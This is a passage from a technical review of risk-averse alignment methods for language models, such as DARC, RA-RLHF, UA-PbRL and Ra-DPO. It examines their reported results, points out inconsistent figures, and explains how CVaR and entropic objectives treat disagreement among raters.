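| Best-of-K | 7.56 | 0.67 | 7.62 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.83 | 0.87 |
| Caution | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.81 | 0.85 |
| MC-Dropout | 7.73 | 0.64 | 7.88 | 0.84 |
| RBoN | 7.71 | 0.62 | 7.95 | 0.81 |
| DeAL | 7.83 | 0.72 | 7.99 | 1.13 |
| DARC, entropic | 7.84 | 0.60 | 8.18 | 0.74 |
| DARC, capped | 7.83 | 0.58 | 8.11 | 0.65 |
| DARC, tie-breaking | 8.08 | 0.55 | 8.34 | 0.65 |

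On the overall average, the entropic rule is barely ahead of Caution and DeAL, and the capped rule ties with DeAL. Both rules have a clearer advantage on the contentious prompts.

The standard deviation can shrink because the least satisfied raters did better or because enthusiastic ratings disappeared. But if ratings are roughly normal, CVaR at 0.5 is the average minus 0.80 standard deviations. By that formula, tie-breaking raised the CVaR over raters from about 7.0 to 7.6. About 0.5 of that increase comes from the higher average and 0.1 from the smaller spread, so most of the benefit to dissatisfied raters came from responses that people liked better in general.

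Zou and colleagues do report a CVaR, which rises from 6.73 to 7.62, but they compute it over the worst tenth of prompts after averaging each prompt's ratings across raters. A system that gave response A on every prompt would score 7.4 on this measure, although a fifth of its readers would rate everything 1. The increase shows that the method did better on its worst prompts, but not whether it served any particular raters better.

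The gains were largest where raters disagreed most. The team sorted 500 prompts into five equal groups by how much raters disagreed about the Best-of-K response. Tie-breaking raised the average score by 0.13 in the group with the least disagreement, where 80 of 100 comparisons were ties, and by 1.04 in the group with the most.

Some of this pattern may come from the sorting. With a handful of ratings, an unusually low one raises the measured disagreement and also lowers the average. Responses in the top group therefore tend to have received low ratings partly by chance, and an alternative would look better even if it were equally good. The effect disappears if one set of raters sorts the prompts and another provides the scores. Zou and colleagues don't describe such a division for this analysis.

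### Why the average rose

If both rules had the true ratings, the risk-averse choice could not have a higher average than the best-of-K choice, and it could easily have a lower one. For roughly normal ratings with a standard deviation of 0.67, the entropic premium at λ = 1 is about 0.22 points, which limits how much lower the entropic rule's average can be. Tie-breaking adds at most another 0.25, so the average could be nearly half a point lower. In the experiment it was half a point higher, so best-of-K must have missed better candidates in the same pool.

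One possible reason is sampling error. An average over a few raters is unreliable, and it is least reliable for contentious responses, so the highest estimate often belongs to a response that got lucky. Zou and colleagues make this point in favour of penalising spread. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is too small here. Suppose the candidates' true averages are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation e. With five candidates, choosing the highest estimate instead of the truly best response loses, on average,

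1.16 · s · (1 − s/√(s² + e²))

This loss is never more than about 0.35e. On MT-Bench, the set of test questions used for the human evaluation, the variance of the most contentious candidate in a pool averaged 0.65, so a typical rater deviation is at most about 0.8. With three raters doing the selecting, e is at most 0.47 and the loss is at most 0.16 points. With a single rater, the loss is at most 0.28 points. Even a perfect rule therefore could not gain 0.52 points by correcting this kind of error alone.

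A better explanation is that Best-of-K was maximising a reward model's scores rather than human ratings. Zou and colleagues write in the main text that all rules use the selection group's ratings, but in the appendix that defines the rules, they take the scores from a reward model. If Best-of-K picked the response with the highest reward model score, the theoretical limit applies only to those scores, and the average human rating could still rise.

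The results for Best-of-Poisson support this reading. It uses the same score as Best-of-K but looks at fewer candidates, and it raised the human average from 7.56 to 7.79. Looking at fewer candidates should have lowered that average if the score were an accurate or merely noisy estimate of it. Every other method in the table also beat Best-of-K. Both results are what one would expect if maximizing the score picks out the reward model's mistakes.

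The spread of ratings could help identify those mistakes. A reader who misses a factual error might give the response a 9, while one who notices it might give it a 4, so avoiding responses that readers disagree about would also avoid flawed ones. Nobody has tested whether this happened here, but it would explain both a higher average and a smaller deviation.

The evaluation also includes two policies trained to tolerate wrong preference labels, cDPO and rDPO. Adding tie-breaking to cDPO raised the human average from 7.80 to 8.03. With rDPO, Best-of-K already scored 8.17, and tie-breaking lowered the average to 8.15 while reducing the rater deviation from 0.69 to 0.58. The rDPO result looks like the trade-off expected in theory, with a very small loss in the average. A designer with a good risk-neutral baseline should probably expect a result closer to this than to a gain of half a point.

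### Figures that do not agree

The size of the human gain is uncertain for another reason. In the version of the paper dated 19 May 2026, several numbers conflict.

Zou and colleagues summarise each method with a trade-off score, the average minus about twice the deviation. This formula matches the reported scores in almost every row of their human results. On the high-disagreement subset, however, the entropic rule should score 8.18 − 2 × 0.74 = 6.70, but they report 7.00. For tie-breaking, the formula gives 7.04, but they report 7.34. Both reported scores are 0.30 points too high, which favours DARC. With the corrected figures, tie-breaking still scores highest among the methods that need no retraining, but the entropic rule falls below the capped rule, which scores 6.81.

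The gain on the most contentious fifth of prompts also has two reported values, 0.72 in the main results (from 7.62 to 8.34) and 1.04 in the analysis by groups. The difference could arise because the appendices define that fifth differently. One ranks prompts by the most contentious candidate in the pool, another by disagreement about the Best-of-K response, and a third by a reward model's estimate of disagreement.

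They can't account for another conflict, which concerns the average gain over the whole set. An appendix that compares ways of scoring the same ratings reports an average gain of 0.13 points from tie-breaking over 500 prompts, a quarter of the 0.52 in the main results. The five groups described above average to 0.52, which matches the main table. The appendix may use a different set of responses, but Zou and colleagues don't explain the difference. All of these figures favour DARC, but the size of the improvement matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use it.

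### Automated scores and the stand-in for disagreement

Few developers can have several people rate every candidate before a system replies. DARC's automated version therefore rewrites each candidate eight times in ways meant to preserve its style, scores the versions with a reward model, and uses the standard deviation of those scores in place of disagreement among human raters. The eight rewrites add about 2% to the response time.

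On these measures, the results of tie-breaking matched the theory. The average reward fell slightly in all four tests, and the spread fell by 16% to 25%.

| Model and test questions | Average reward, Best-of-K | Average reward, tie-breaking | Spread, Best-of-K | Spread, tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 4.53 | 4.46 | 6.50 | 5.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 4.52 | 4.38 | 7.46 | 5.60 |
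| Qwen2.5 7B, MT-Bench | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.54 | 2.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3.29 | 3.18 | 3.11 | 2.36 |

On the 20% of prompts with the largest spread, the average reward fell by 0.09 to 0.30. These reward-model points aren't directly comparable to points on the human scale, but the direction of the difference is informative. The tie-breaking rule loses to best-of-K on the score that best-of-K maximises but wins when people do the rating.

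Some of the reported spreads are implausibly large for clipped scores. Zou and colleagues say they clip reward scores to between −10 and 10 and rarely need to. Yet the average standard deviation under Best-of-K is 10.22 for Llama on AlpacaEval's high-spread prompts. With clipped scores, that would require nearly half of the versions of a typical response to score 10 and the rest −10. The reported figures probably use unclipped scores, in which case the reward model's scores change greatly when a response is reworded.

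Sensitivity to rewording differs from disagreement between people. A reward model that had learned the average of 7.4 for response A might give every paraphrase of A about 7.4, so its spread would be close to zero even though a fifth of readers hated the response. To check the substitute, the team compared it with human disagreement about the Best-of-K responses and found a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean that both put the prompts in the same order. After adjusting for average reward and length, the correlation was 0.41. Of the 100 prompts the substitute ranked as most contentious, 64 were also among the top 100 for human raters, compared with 20 expected by chance.

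That helps find prompts on which people are likely to differ, and Zou and colleagues recommend it as a screening signal, not as a measurement of how much people disagree. But the check compares one response per prompt across many prompts, whereas DARC has to compare several responses to the same prompt. A substitute could do well at the first task and fail at the second. For example, controversial subjects might produce high spread in every candidate response, which would help rank the prompts but not choose among the responses.

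Another test used three reward models to favour candidates that none of them scored badly. Tie-breaking beat Best-of-K on 296 of 500 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36. The same three models selected and judged the responses, so this result is weaker evidence than the human ratings.

### Matching drivers with riders

Hudson and colleagues test options other than text by simulating a ridesharing platform that assigns drivers to riders without knowing which routes the drivers will take. Each road segment has a cost that varies between drivers, and each driver takes the route with the lowest total cost to them. The platform has data on the segments' features and the share of drivers who used each segment, but not on the costs. From this data, it learns a distribution of preferences that reproduces those shares.

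The platform then draws many sets of preferences from the learned distribution and works out how each driver would travel to each rider. It picks the assignment with the lowest CVaR, which is the average total cost over the worst 5% of these scenarios. Because the cost is summed over all riders, this objective guards against scenarios that are bad for the platform as a whole. The total could still look acceptable when one rider has a very long wait.

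The main result concerns surprise, which for an assignment W is

(E_true[cost of W] − E_predicted[cost of W])²

The method reduced average surprise by a factor of 2.4 to 114 compared with a risk-neutral planner that knew the drivers' true average preferences, and by a factor of 1.6 to 25 compared with other risk-averse methods. These factors apply to squared errors, so the largest reductions, 114 and 25, correspond to reductions in the typical error by factors of about 11 and 5.

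Surprise measures how well the platform predicted the cost, not how satisfied anyone was with it. Suppose half of the drivers take a 10-minute route and half take an 18-minute one. A platform that expects everyone to take the short route predicts 10 minutes when the true average is 14, for a surprise of 16. A platform that knows about the split predicts 14 and has a surprise of zero. Riders wait equally long in both cases. An assignment that made everybody an hour late would also have zero surprise if the platform had predicted the delay.

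The measure also does not give higher scores for risk aversion. If the predicted distribution equals the true one, the two expectations are equal for every assignment, including the risk-neutral one. The risk-neutral planner in the comparison did badly because it planned from average preferences alone. A fair test of the objective would give both planners the same full distribution and compare their average and worst-case costs.

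Surprise also weights early and late arrivals equally, so Hudson and colleagues report disappointment as well, which counts only late arrivals. The rival methods did much better on that measure. Their drivers often arrived earlier than predicted and seldom later, which the team takes as a sign of excessive caution. A rider who mainly dislikes waiting might be happy with that. The simulation doesn't measure rider satisfaction, so it can't settle the question, and its drivers' preferences come from a formula.

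## Experiments that train a model on a risk-averse objective

Selection rules such as DARC can only pick from responses that a policy has already generated. Training changes what the policy generates, so a risk-averse objective could make responses that nobody hates more common. Training also gives the policy many more chances to find responses that the reward model wrongly scores as safe.

During training, the score also varies with the prompt, the policy's own samples and, in robot tasks, the environment, and a developer averages over all of these. Researchers have guarded against low values in several of these distributions, but most have not targeted the low ratings of dissatisfied people. Dorka's experiment comes closest to doing so.

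### Low ratings of a single response

In 2024, Dorka trained two policies from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. He first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then ran reinforcement learning twice against his quantile reward model. One run used the average of the predicted distribution as its reward. The other used the expected utility E[−exp(−λr)], which he approximated by applying the exponential to each quantile and averaging.

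Both runs used an algorithm called RLOO. The policy generates two responses to each prompt, and RLOO makes each response more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the other's.

Dorka's plots show that by the end of training, the risk-averse policy had higher estimates for the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25, and both policies had a similar average reward. He concludes that the risk-averse policy produces fewer extremely poor responses, but he doesn't count them. The estimates can rise even if that number doesn't fall, for instance if most responses improve slightly and a few terrible ones stay the same.

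He also gives no value for λ, so it is hard to tell how cautious the second run was. The attribute scores behind his rewards run from 0 to 1, so a small gain at the bottom of the scale counts e^λ times as much as the same gain at the top. That ratio is 1.6 at λ = 0.5, which is close to risk-neutral, and 148 at λ = 5, where the objective depends almost entirely on the worst ratings.

The KL penalty may also have been effectively stronger in the risk-averse run. Near a reward r, the utility multiplies small differences in reward by λ · exp(−λr), which is at most 1/(e · r) for any λ. At r = 0.5 this limit is 0.74. If both runs used the same β, the penalty was therefore at least a third larger relative to differences in reward in the risk-averse run, for responses that score around 0.5. Dorka reports neither β nor any rescaling of the utility, so some of the difference between the policies could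 come from how far each one moved from its starting model.

The experiment used the same reward model to train and evaluate the policies. The model's average prediction is a good guide to which of two responses is better. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a benchmark of such pairs, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts single scores. But RewardBench doesn't test the low quantiles, and a policy could have learned to write responses for which the model predicts a narrow spread, whether or not the actual spread is narrow.

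It is also unclear how much of that spread represents disagreement between people. More than half of the 19 attributes are scores from AI judges, and averaging quantiles across attributes hides conflicts between the attributes. Because the lowest quantile is 0.05, a group of critics smaller than 5% of raters could have no effect on the utility, however large λ is. Finding out whether readers like A's two critics are better off would require having several people rate the responses of both policies, which Dorka did not do.

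### Why the exponential utility also penalises the policy's own randomness

For a single response, the expected utility and the entropic value always rank two options in the same order. The rankings can differ when a developer averages each measure over the responses that a policy samples.

Let V(y) be the entropic value of response y over its raters. From the definition of V, the average penalty E[exp(−λr)] for that response equals exp(−λV(y)). The average utility over the policy's samples is then

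E_y[U(y)] = −E_y[exp(−λV(y))]

Converting this back into rating points, as the entropic value does, gives

−(1/λ) · log E_y[exp(−λV(y))]

This is the entropic value formula again, applied to V(y) across samples. By Jensen's inequality, it is never higher than the plain average E_y[V(y)], and it is strictly lower whenever the policy's responses differ in V. Averaging the utility therefore penalizes both disagreement among raters and variation among responses, while averaging the entropic value penalizes only disagreement among raters.

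Suppose one policy answers a prompt half of the time with a response everybody rates 9 and half of the time with one everybody rates 5, while a second policy always gives a response everybody rates 6.5. Because the raters agree on each response, its entropic value equals its rating. The first policy therefore has the higher average entropic value, 7 against 6.5. At λ = 0.5, however, the second policy has the higher average utility, −0.039 against −0.047. The first policy's average utility is the same as that of a constant rating of 6.13.

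An unconstrained policy would maximize the average of either objective by always giving the response with the highest V, because both averages are linear in the policy's probabilities. The choice of objective matters when something keeps the policy random, as a KL penalty does.

In this example, everybody rates three responses 1, 7 and 9, and the starting model produces each equally often. The table shows the best policy for each objective at λ = 0.5. The two values of β differ because the utility maps all three scores into a range of about 0.6.

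| Reward | β | Share rated 1 | Share rated 7 | Share rated 9 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic value | 2 | 1.3% | 26.5% | 72.1% | 8.36 |
| Expected utility | 0.1 | 0.14% | 45.2% | 54.7% | 8.09 |

Training on the utility makes the bad response about nine times rarer, but it hardly distinguishes between the responses scored 7 and 9, and it lowers the average score by 0.28. A developer might well want this trade-off. The caution still concerns only which response the policy happens to write, since the example has no dissatisfied minority.

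The argument extends to prompts, because training also averages over them and the same network must answer them all. At λ = 0.5 on this scale, raising a response from 1 to 3 adds about 20 times as much utility as raising another from 7 to 9, even if they answer different prompts. The higher low quantiles in Dorka's plots could therefore partly reflect fewer responses that everyone would dislike, without any change in how he treats disagreement. A developer who wants to protect only raters can convert each response's utility into its entropic value before averaging.

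### Rewards inferred from few comparisons

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applies risk aversion to the uncertainty that comes from a reward model's lack of data. Its method, UA-PbRL, learns from comparisons between trajectories, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions. Some trajectories appear in many comparisons and others in only a few, but a standard Bradley-Terry fit doesn't record how little evidence there is about the less-compared trajectories.

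UA-PbRL treats comparisons as votes. For each trajectory, it estimates a Beta distribution over the probability that the trajectory would beat an average one. A trajectory that won 3 of 4 comparisons has the same win rate as one that won 30 of 40, but with a uniform prior, the standard deviation of the Beta distribution is 0.18 for the first and 0.07 for the second. The method combines this distribution with the comparisons to produce a reward, then trains a model to predict the mean and standard deviation of the reward at every step.

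The policy maximises CVaR at α = 0.1. It keeps a threshold for the total reward and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it. If the threshold is 10 and the policy has already received a reward of 4, the threshold for the remaining steps becomes 6 (ignoring discounting). This follows the threshold formula for CVaR that Ni and Lai use. Xu and colleagues define CVaR using the largest value over all reweightings instead of the smallest, which for rewards would average the best outcomes. This is probably a notation error, because their update rule penalises shortfalls.

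In a small grid world, one route passed through a region where the agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated labels favoured that route 60% of the time. When the researchers raised this share to 70% and then 80%, the gap in average reward between the routes grew, but the difference in variance stayed roughly the same. If the variance had measured how divided the votes were, it should have fallen, because the variance of a single vote is 0.24 at 60% and 0.16 at 80%. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that the uncertainty comes mainly from the dataset. The method's caution should therefore fade as comparisons accumulate, like other caution about estimation error.

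The cleanest comparison of objectives used two simulated robots, an ant and a swimmer, which had to reach a target on the far side of a region where their movements became noisy. Xu and colleagues trained the robots with the full method and with a version that kept the same reward model but maximised the average. They ran four seeds with 100 test episodes each.

| Robot | Objective | Average reward | Average reward, worst 10% of episodes | Average steps in noisy region |
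|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Risk-neutral | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 |
| Ant | CVaR, α = 0.1 | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |
| Swimmer | Risk-neutral | −2,575 | −4,070 | 230.8 |
| Swimmer | CVaR, α = 0.1 | −2,913 | −3,498 | 113.6 |

Here risk aversion lowers average reward, as theory predicts. The ant's average reward falls by 128 points while its reward in the worst episodes rises by 420. For the swimmer, the average falls by 338 and the reward in the worst episodes rises by 572. However, these results measure risk across episodes, and an episode goes badly mainly because of noise in the environment. The training data link the risk from noise to the risk from sparse data by design, because routes through the noisy region vary more and so each appears in fewer comparisons. A formula also generated the labels, so the experiments did not involve any person's dissatisfaction.

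Xu and colleagues used real human comparisons for four tasks with walking and running robots. UA-PbRL scored highest in the worst tenth of episodes on all four tasks and had the highest average on three. On one walking task, it averaged 1,153 overall and 932 in the worst tenth, compared with 919 and 601 for the best other method. Xu and colleagues don't report results for a risk-neutral version of UA-PbRL on these tasks, so the improvement could come from the reward model as much as from CVaR.

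The design of the added risks also explains how a cautious policy could score higher on average. In the running task, each step above a speed limit carried a 10% chance of losing 70 points, an expected loss of 7 points. The human labels came from the original task, which had no such penalty, so training on them did not directly discourage high speeds. UA-PbRL avoided high speeds because they were rare in the data. Including the penalty in a risk-neutral objective would also have discouraged them.

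The last experiment fine-tuned two language models on 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset. GPT-4o then compared their responses with the original models' responses to 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm, giving priority to safety.

| Training method | Win rate, TinyLlama 1.1B | Win rate, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Distributional preference learning | 60.7% | 62.9% |
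| UA-PbRL | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The gap between UA-PbRL and distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, is one prompt for the smaller model and eight for the larger. Xu and colleagues trained both methods with a risk-averse objective, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of risk aversion. Standard RLHF differs from UA-PbRL in both its reward model and its objective, so comparing those two can't isolate the effect of the objective. A win rate is also an average over prompts, so it doesn't measure whether the worst responses improved.

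The result may depend on the data the researchers chose. They selected comparisons so that safe responses outnumbered harmful ones, which made harmful text rare and therefore uncertain. If careful refusals were rare instead, the same risk aversion could make a policy less likely to refuse. It could also penalize responses that suit a small group of readers, only because few comparisons include anything like them.

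### The worst prompts and outputs

Earlier work applies CVaR to a policy's outputs across many prompts. One such method is RA-RLHF, from *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025). In each training step, the policy writes one completion for each prompt in a batch, and a fixed reward model scores the completions. The policy learns from the whole batch at first, but the method gradually discards high-scoring completions until the policy learns only from those with the lowest scores. RA-RLHF trains for a single fixed risk level, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* points out.

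With one completion per prompt, a low score can mean that the prompt was hard or that the policy happened to sample a poor completion. RA-RLHF doesn't distinguish between the two, so it is averse to the combined risk from prompts and sampling. It doesn't account for disagreement among raters, because the reward model gives each completion a single score.

The RA-RLHF update, which Chaudhary and colleagues describe as a simplification, differs from the usual CVaR gradient in a way that could matter. Suppose a policy has three equally likely completions for a prompt, scored 1, 3 and 9, and training keeps the two lowest. The usual estimate weights each kept completion by its score minus the cut-off, here 1 − 3 and 3 − 3, so it makes the 1 less likely and the other two more likely. RA-RLHF instead compares each kept completion with the prediction of a critic, a second network trained on the same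 low-scoring completions. If the critic predicts 2, the update moves probability from the 1 to the 3 without rewarding the 9. The difference should matter less when most low scores come from hard prompts rather than unlucky samples.

The researchers tested RA-RLHF on three tasks. In one, the model completed a film review from its opening, and an automatic classifier rewarded positive sentiment. In the other two, it continued text from online comments and other sources, and a classifier rewarded low toxicity. Most runs used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The baselines included supervised fine-tuning on positive or non-toxic text, standard RLHF from the same fine-tuned model, and Quark, a method that trains a model to unlearn unwanted behaviour. The table gives average scores on the worst prompts; higher scores are better.

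| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Quark | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment | −2.47 | −2.01 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, non-toxicity | 0.53 | 1.52 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity | 1.15 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

RA-RLHF came first on all three. Its toxicity gains over RLHF are large compared with the variation between the three training seeds. The sentiment gain is less certain, because the two methods differed by 0.72 while the standard deviation across seeds was 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF. A single-seed run with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, improved the sentiment score on the worst prompts from −1.51 to −1.11.

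"Worst" in these results refers to the prompts. For the film reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues scored the sentiment of each prompt, kept the prompts at or below −2.5, and averaged the scores of their completions. This measures how well a policy handles those prompts on average. A policy that produced one vile completion in a hundred could still score well, even though rare, severe outputs are the stated reason for using CVaR. Averaging the lowest-scoring completions would have tested for such outputs more directly.

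Chaudhary and colleagues also say that RA-RLHF outperforms RLHF over all prompts, and their plots of reward against prompt difficulty support this. Since a cautious policy can't beat a fully optimised risk-neutral one on average, the RLHF baseline probably had room to improve. RA-RLHF may have moved further from its starting model. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, was 47.4 on positive film reviews, compared with 44.3 for RLHF. The researchers attribute the increase to more aggressive changes in the policy. RLHF with a weaker KL penalty might have gained some of the same reward.

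The tasks do not represent dissatisfied readers. One sample prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then ends mid-sentence at "The acting". RA-RLHF continues with "was fantastic and I loved", which raises the sentiment score but reverses the reviewer's opinion. The reviewer might reasonably have preferred a lower-scoring completion.

### Constraints on low rewards and high costs

Maximising CVaR lets a policy trade one part of the tail against another. Some designers instead set requirements that the distribution of outputs must meet. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets a user request an improvement at any quantile of one or more rewards. The method enforces these requests by adding terms to the ordinary RLHF reward.

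A quantile requirement can be written as a reward because it limits an average. For the 0.05 quantile to be at least 5, no more than about 5% of outputs can score below 5, and that share is the average of a variable that equals 1 for outputs below 5 and 0 for the rest. A developer can therefore subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every output that scores below 5, and raise the penalty until few enough of them remain. Because an output that scores 4.9 gets the same penalty as one that scores 1, this encourages the policy to improve outputs just below 5, and the few still allowed below 5 can be arbitrarily bad.

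Wang and colleagues tested the method on conversation and code generation. They report significantly better quality in the tails they targeted and steady overall performance. In code generation, the low tail includes insecure programs, where the aim is to avoid faults rather than to satisfy people with different tastes. The requirements apply to the distribution of a policy's outputs under given rewards. If a reward model has already averaged over raters, response A has a reward of 7.4 in that distribution, well above a threshold of 5.

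*Safe RLHF*, an earlier method and a baseline for much of this work, learns one score for helpfulness and another for harm, and keeps the expected harm within a limit. Chaudhary and colleagues object that this lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. If 99 responses have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces this limit with a condition based on stochastic dominance, in a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). In its simplest form, the condition requires that, for every cost level, the share of a policy's responses with costs above that level is no larger than a reference policy's share. If the reference policy's costs never exceed 5, the policy in the example fails because 1% of its responses cost 50.

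Such a condition avoids the need to choose α. A policy whose costs are no higher at any quantile is at least as good on the average cost, on CVaR at every α and on any other weighted average of the quantiles. But the condition is demanding, because a policy that halves the cost of almost every response fails strict dominance if one rare response becomes slightly worse than anything in the reference.

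The RAD experiments used BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about harmful responses, and then HarmBench, a separate set of tests. The trained policies were more harmless than both *Safe RLHF* and a supervised baseline, including on the unfamiliar tests. Their helpfulness was "competitive" with that of *Safe RLHF*, which could mean it was slightly lower. As with the other methods that work on outputs, these results concern responses with high estimated costs, and a fifth of readers could still hate a response that a learned cost model rates as harmless.

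### Opponents in a preference game

Horwitz and colleagues study games in which a policy's score is its win rate against an opponent. The risk-averse version of the objective gives more weight to opponents against which the policy does badly.

Suppose a policy faces three equally common opponents, and people prefer its responses to theirs 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. Its average win rate is 60%, and its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 40%. A second policy that wins 55% of the time against each opponent has a lower average but a higher CVaR, so a designer who is cautious about opponents picks the second.

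That choice does not necessarily protect anyone. The 45% who prefer the opponent's response could be the same people in all three matches, so the steadier policy would never give them the response they prefer. The first policy could give every person the response they prefer in at least one match. A designer would have to track each person or group across opponents to detect this difference, and make the objective risk-averse across people as well as opponents.

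Horwitz and colleagues' finding that cautious policies kept their average win rates is less surprising in a game than in ordinary training. The ceiling on the average loss and the rule that the average can't rise both assume that the two objectives are applied to the same distribution. In a game, changing the objective can also change the opponents that training produces. Average win rates are informative only when both policies play the same outside opponents, because any policy playing a copy of itself wins half the time, however good its responses are.

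### Drift from the starting model

Risk measures can also limit how far training moves a policy. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that a KL penalty may not be enough in applications that need tight control of risk. Its method, Ra-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The weakness of a KL penalty is that it averages over prompts. If a policy behaves exactly like its starting model on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% almost always gives responses that were about 150 times rarer under the starting model, the divergence is about 5 on those prompts but only 0.05 on average. A penalty based on the worst 1% of prompts would use the full 5.

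Ra-DPO uses nested risk measures, which apply a risk measure at each step of the text. A nested measure starts at the last step, replaces the uncertain outcome with a cautious value, adds that value to the outcome of the step before, and repeats this back to the first step. This can be much stricter than applying the same risk measure once to the total.

If each of 20 steps has an independent 50% chance of adding one unit of drift, the average total is 10. CVaR at 0.5, applied once to the total, averages the worst half of the outcomes and gives about 11.8. Applied at every step, it counts each step as a full unit and gives 20, the worst possible total. A risk level of 0.5 can therefore be far more cautious in a nested measure than in one applied once to the total, and the difference grows with the length of the response.

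Limiting how far a policy drifts from its starting model has little to do with protecting dissatisfied raters. If the starting model already gives A on most prompts of a certain kind, a policy that stays close to it will keep giving A, and A's critics will still rate A 1. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, addresses risk control in training under safety constraints. A safety constraint would help A's critics only if its cost reflected what they disliked about A.

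## How the risk parameter is set, and what parameter sweeps show

A designer who has chosen a risk-averse formula still has to set its risk parameter. The obvious approach is to try several values, measure the average and the lower tail at each, and stop adding caution when the gain in the lower tail no longer justifies the loss in the average. Two projects have published sweeps that do part of this, one for selecting responses and one for training a policy.

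### DARC's risk coefficient and tolerance

Zou and colleagues varied DARC's settings on fixed pools of candidates. Raising the risk coefficient λ improved results quickly at first, but the gains levelled off at moderate values of λ. They then held λ fixed and widened the tolerance of the tie-breaking rule, so that it could choose candidates further below the best entropic value. This also helped at first, but widening the tolerance too far made the results slightly worse.

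Part of the plateau follows from the definition of the entropic value, which for n scores always lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus log(n)/λ. With nine scores per candidate and λ = 1, it is within 2.2 points of the lowest score. Reward-model scores in DARC's automated tests had standard deviations of about 3 to 7 points, so at λ = 1 the rule already comes close to picking the candidate whose lowest score is highest, and a larger λ can't change much. Human ratings in the same project had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a plateau in reward-model scores gives little evidence of where the gains would flatten for people. The decline at loose tolerances is also expected, because a rule with unlimited tolerance picks the least contentious candidate however poor it is.

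The sweep plots gains in a trade-off score and in CVaR over prompts, but not in average reward, so it doesn't show how much average reward is lost through caution. The trade-off score is the average reward minus 1.99 times the spread, so it can rise while the average falls. For Llama on MT-Bench, tie-breaking lowered the average reward by 0.07 but raised the trade-off score by 2.35.

### One policy for many risk levels

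A sweep is expensive when every value of α needs its own training run. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes a way to train a single policy that takes α as an input along with the prompt. Each training step draws a batch of prompts and pairs each prompt with a risk level from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The policy writes 32 responses to each prompt, and each response gets a reward minus a KL charge:

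G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x, α) / π_ref(y|x) )

Training maximises the CVaR of G over the responses to one prompt, then averages over prompts and risk levels. A small second network predicts the threshold b in the CVaR formula. Separate policies trained this way for each risk level usually did better than RA-RLHF, which keeps only the lowest-scoring completions.

The policy receives the risk level α through five small sets of adjustments to its attention layers, which relate words to one another. A gating network mixes the five sets according to α. This adds about 1% to the parameters of a 70-million-parameter model and worked better than writing the risk level into the prompt.

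The researchers tested the policy at risk levels it had not seen in training, sampling 64 responses per prompt and averaging the scores of the lowest-scoring share. On a safety task, where scores were around 9, the single policy came within 0.04 points of separate RA-RLHF policies trained for each level. A language model judge also rated them about equal, with the separate policies winning 49% to 56% of comparisons across three tasks. Training only at α = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 lowered the safety score at α = 0.8 from 9.19 to 9.01, so the policy interpolates between risk levels better than it extrapolates.

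A theorem in the paper bounds the error at unseen risk levels, but the bound is too loose to help here. For a grid that starts at 0.1 with steps of 0.2, the bound is at least four times the full range of possible scores, so the case for interpolation rests on empirical results.

The RA-RLHF policies trained at fixed risk levels come closest to forming a trade-off curve. The table shows their scores over the worst 20% and worst 80% of responses for the 70-million-parameter model.

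| Trained at α | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On the safety task, the policy trained at 0.1 does far better in the worst fifth and loses almost nothing over the worst 80%. Film reviews show the expected trade-off, with a gain of 0.37 in the worst fifth and a loss of 0.10 over the worst 80%. These tests stop at 80%, so they don't include the plain average.

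The film-review trade-off may not be real. The scores are probabilities, so none can exceed 1. The policy trained at 0.9 reportedly averages 0.69 over its worst 60% of responses. Even if every other response scored 1, its average over the worst 80% would be only 0.77, but the reported value is 0.89. A value of 0.77 would be below the most cautious policy's 0.79, and the trade-off would disappear. The standard deviations across training seeds, about 0.25, are also larger than the supposed loss.

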